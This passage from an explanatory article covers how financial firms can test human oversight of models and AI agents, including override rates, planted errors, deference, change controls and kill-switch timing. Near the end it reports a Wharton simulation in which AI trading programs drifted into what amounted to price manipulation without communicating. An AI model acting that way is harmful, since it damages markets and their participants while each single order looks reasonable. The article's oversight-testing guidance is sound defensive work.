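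Override rates near zero or very high also deserve investigation. Suppose validators find that 1% of a model's outputs contain mistakes a person could spot. A reviewer who caught half of them would override about 5 outputs in 1,000, and the chance of her overriding none of 1,000 would be below 1%. Zero overrides would then be strong evidence that she isn't checking. But zero is the right rate if the model makes no such mistakes, so the firm should consider the override rate together with the results for planted errors.

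| | She catches most planted errors | She misses most planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| She overrides almost nothing | The model probably suits the job | Her approval is probably a formality |
| She overrides most outputs | The model is probably weak, provided she lets sound outputs through | She is probably substituting her own opinion |

A supervisor can rely on the reasons in the override log only if the software stops the trader from rewriting them once she knows the outcome. The firm can also measure how much she defers to the model by having the software hide a random tenth of the model's forecasts until she has written her own. Suppose she and the model agree on the direction 65% of the time when its forecast is hidden, but she goes along with 95% of the forecasts she sees first. The difference of 30 percentage points measures her deference. Some deference is sensible if the model is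 more accurate than she is, but at 95% the firm gets very little independent judgement from her.

Giving different people the rights to change a model and to approve the change would address the weakness at Two Sigma. A researcher could propose a new parameter, but only someone with no stake in the result could put it into use. The firm can test this control by having an employee attempt a harmless change without approval, then recording whether the system blocks it and how long anyone takes to notice. Software can also compare the live model with the approved version every night. The alleged scheme at Two Sigma lasted 21 months, and a nightly comparison could have revealed an unauthorised change within a day. The comparison can't detect a model that passed its approval tests on misleading data, so the approver has to choose the data and rerun the tests.

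### Testing people who work with research agents

Most financial firms in the British survey use AI agents to support people's decisions, but few let them trade. DIGIT reports that 80% of the firms that completed the survey used agents for decision support, and 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules. No more than 9% expected to use agents for tasks such as executing trades within the next year. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to decide trades.

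Having a person make the final decision offers limited protection if that person sees only what the agent has written. Suppose an agent reads a pump maker's accounts and recent news, then writes a note recommending the shares. A tester could change the company's net debt in the note from €310 million to €130 million, which an analyst should catch by checking the accounts. Deleting a paragraph about a departing executive is a harder test, because everything left in the note is true. An analyst who catches wrong figures but not missing facts needs to search for news herself before reading the agent's note.

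Agents also produce text faster than people can check it. If an agent writes 40 notes a day and each takes half an hour to verify, checking them all takes 20 hours. An analyst with six hours can verify 12. The firm can ask for fewer notes or have her check only the facts that support each recommendation. When it calculates her override rate, it should count rejected recommendations and changed conclusions but not edits to the wording. Otherwise, an analyst who only tidies up sentences will seem to be reviewing the notes carefully.

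An agent's written instructions need the same protection as a model's parameters. An analyst who can rewrite them could make the agent recommend a share she already likes, then approve the recommendation as if it were independent. Suppliers can also change an agent's behaviour, so the firm should repeat its tests after each update. A firm can run the test of planting errors in an agent's notes without knowing how the agent works, which makes it useful for firms that otherwise rely on suppliers' assurances.

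If an agent can place orders, the firm also has to test how quickly someone can stop it. In a simulated market, the tester makes the agent repeat an order, then measures how long a person takes to notice and how long it then takes to stop the orders. If noticing takes four minutes and stopping takes ten seconds, a better kill function won't help much.

Tests inside one firm can miss problems that arise between firms. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School study that simulated AI programs trading with one another. Without communicating, the programs could gradually arrive at what amounted to price manipulation by reacting to each other's trades. A reviewer at one firm might see only reasonable orders. Supervisors are better placed to notice a pattern across firms. Legal 500 reports that the FCA has said its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses.
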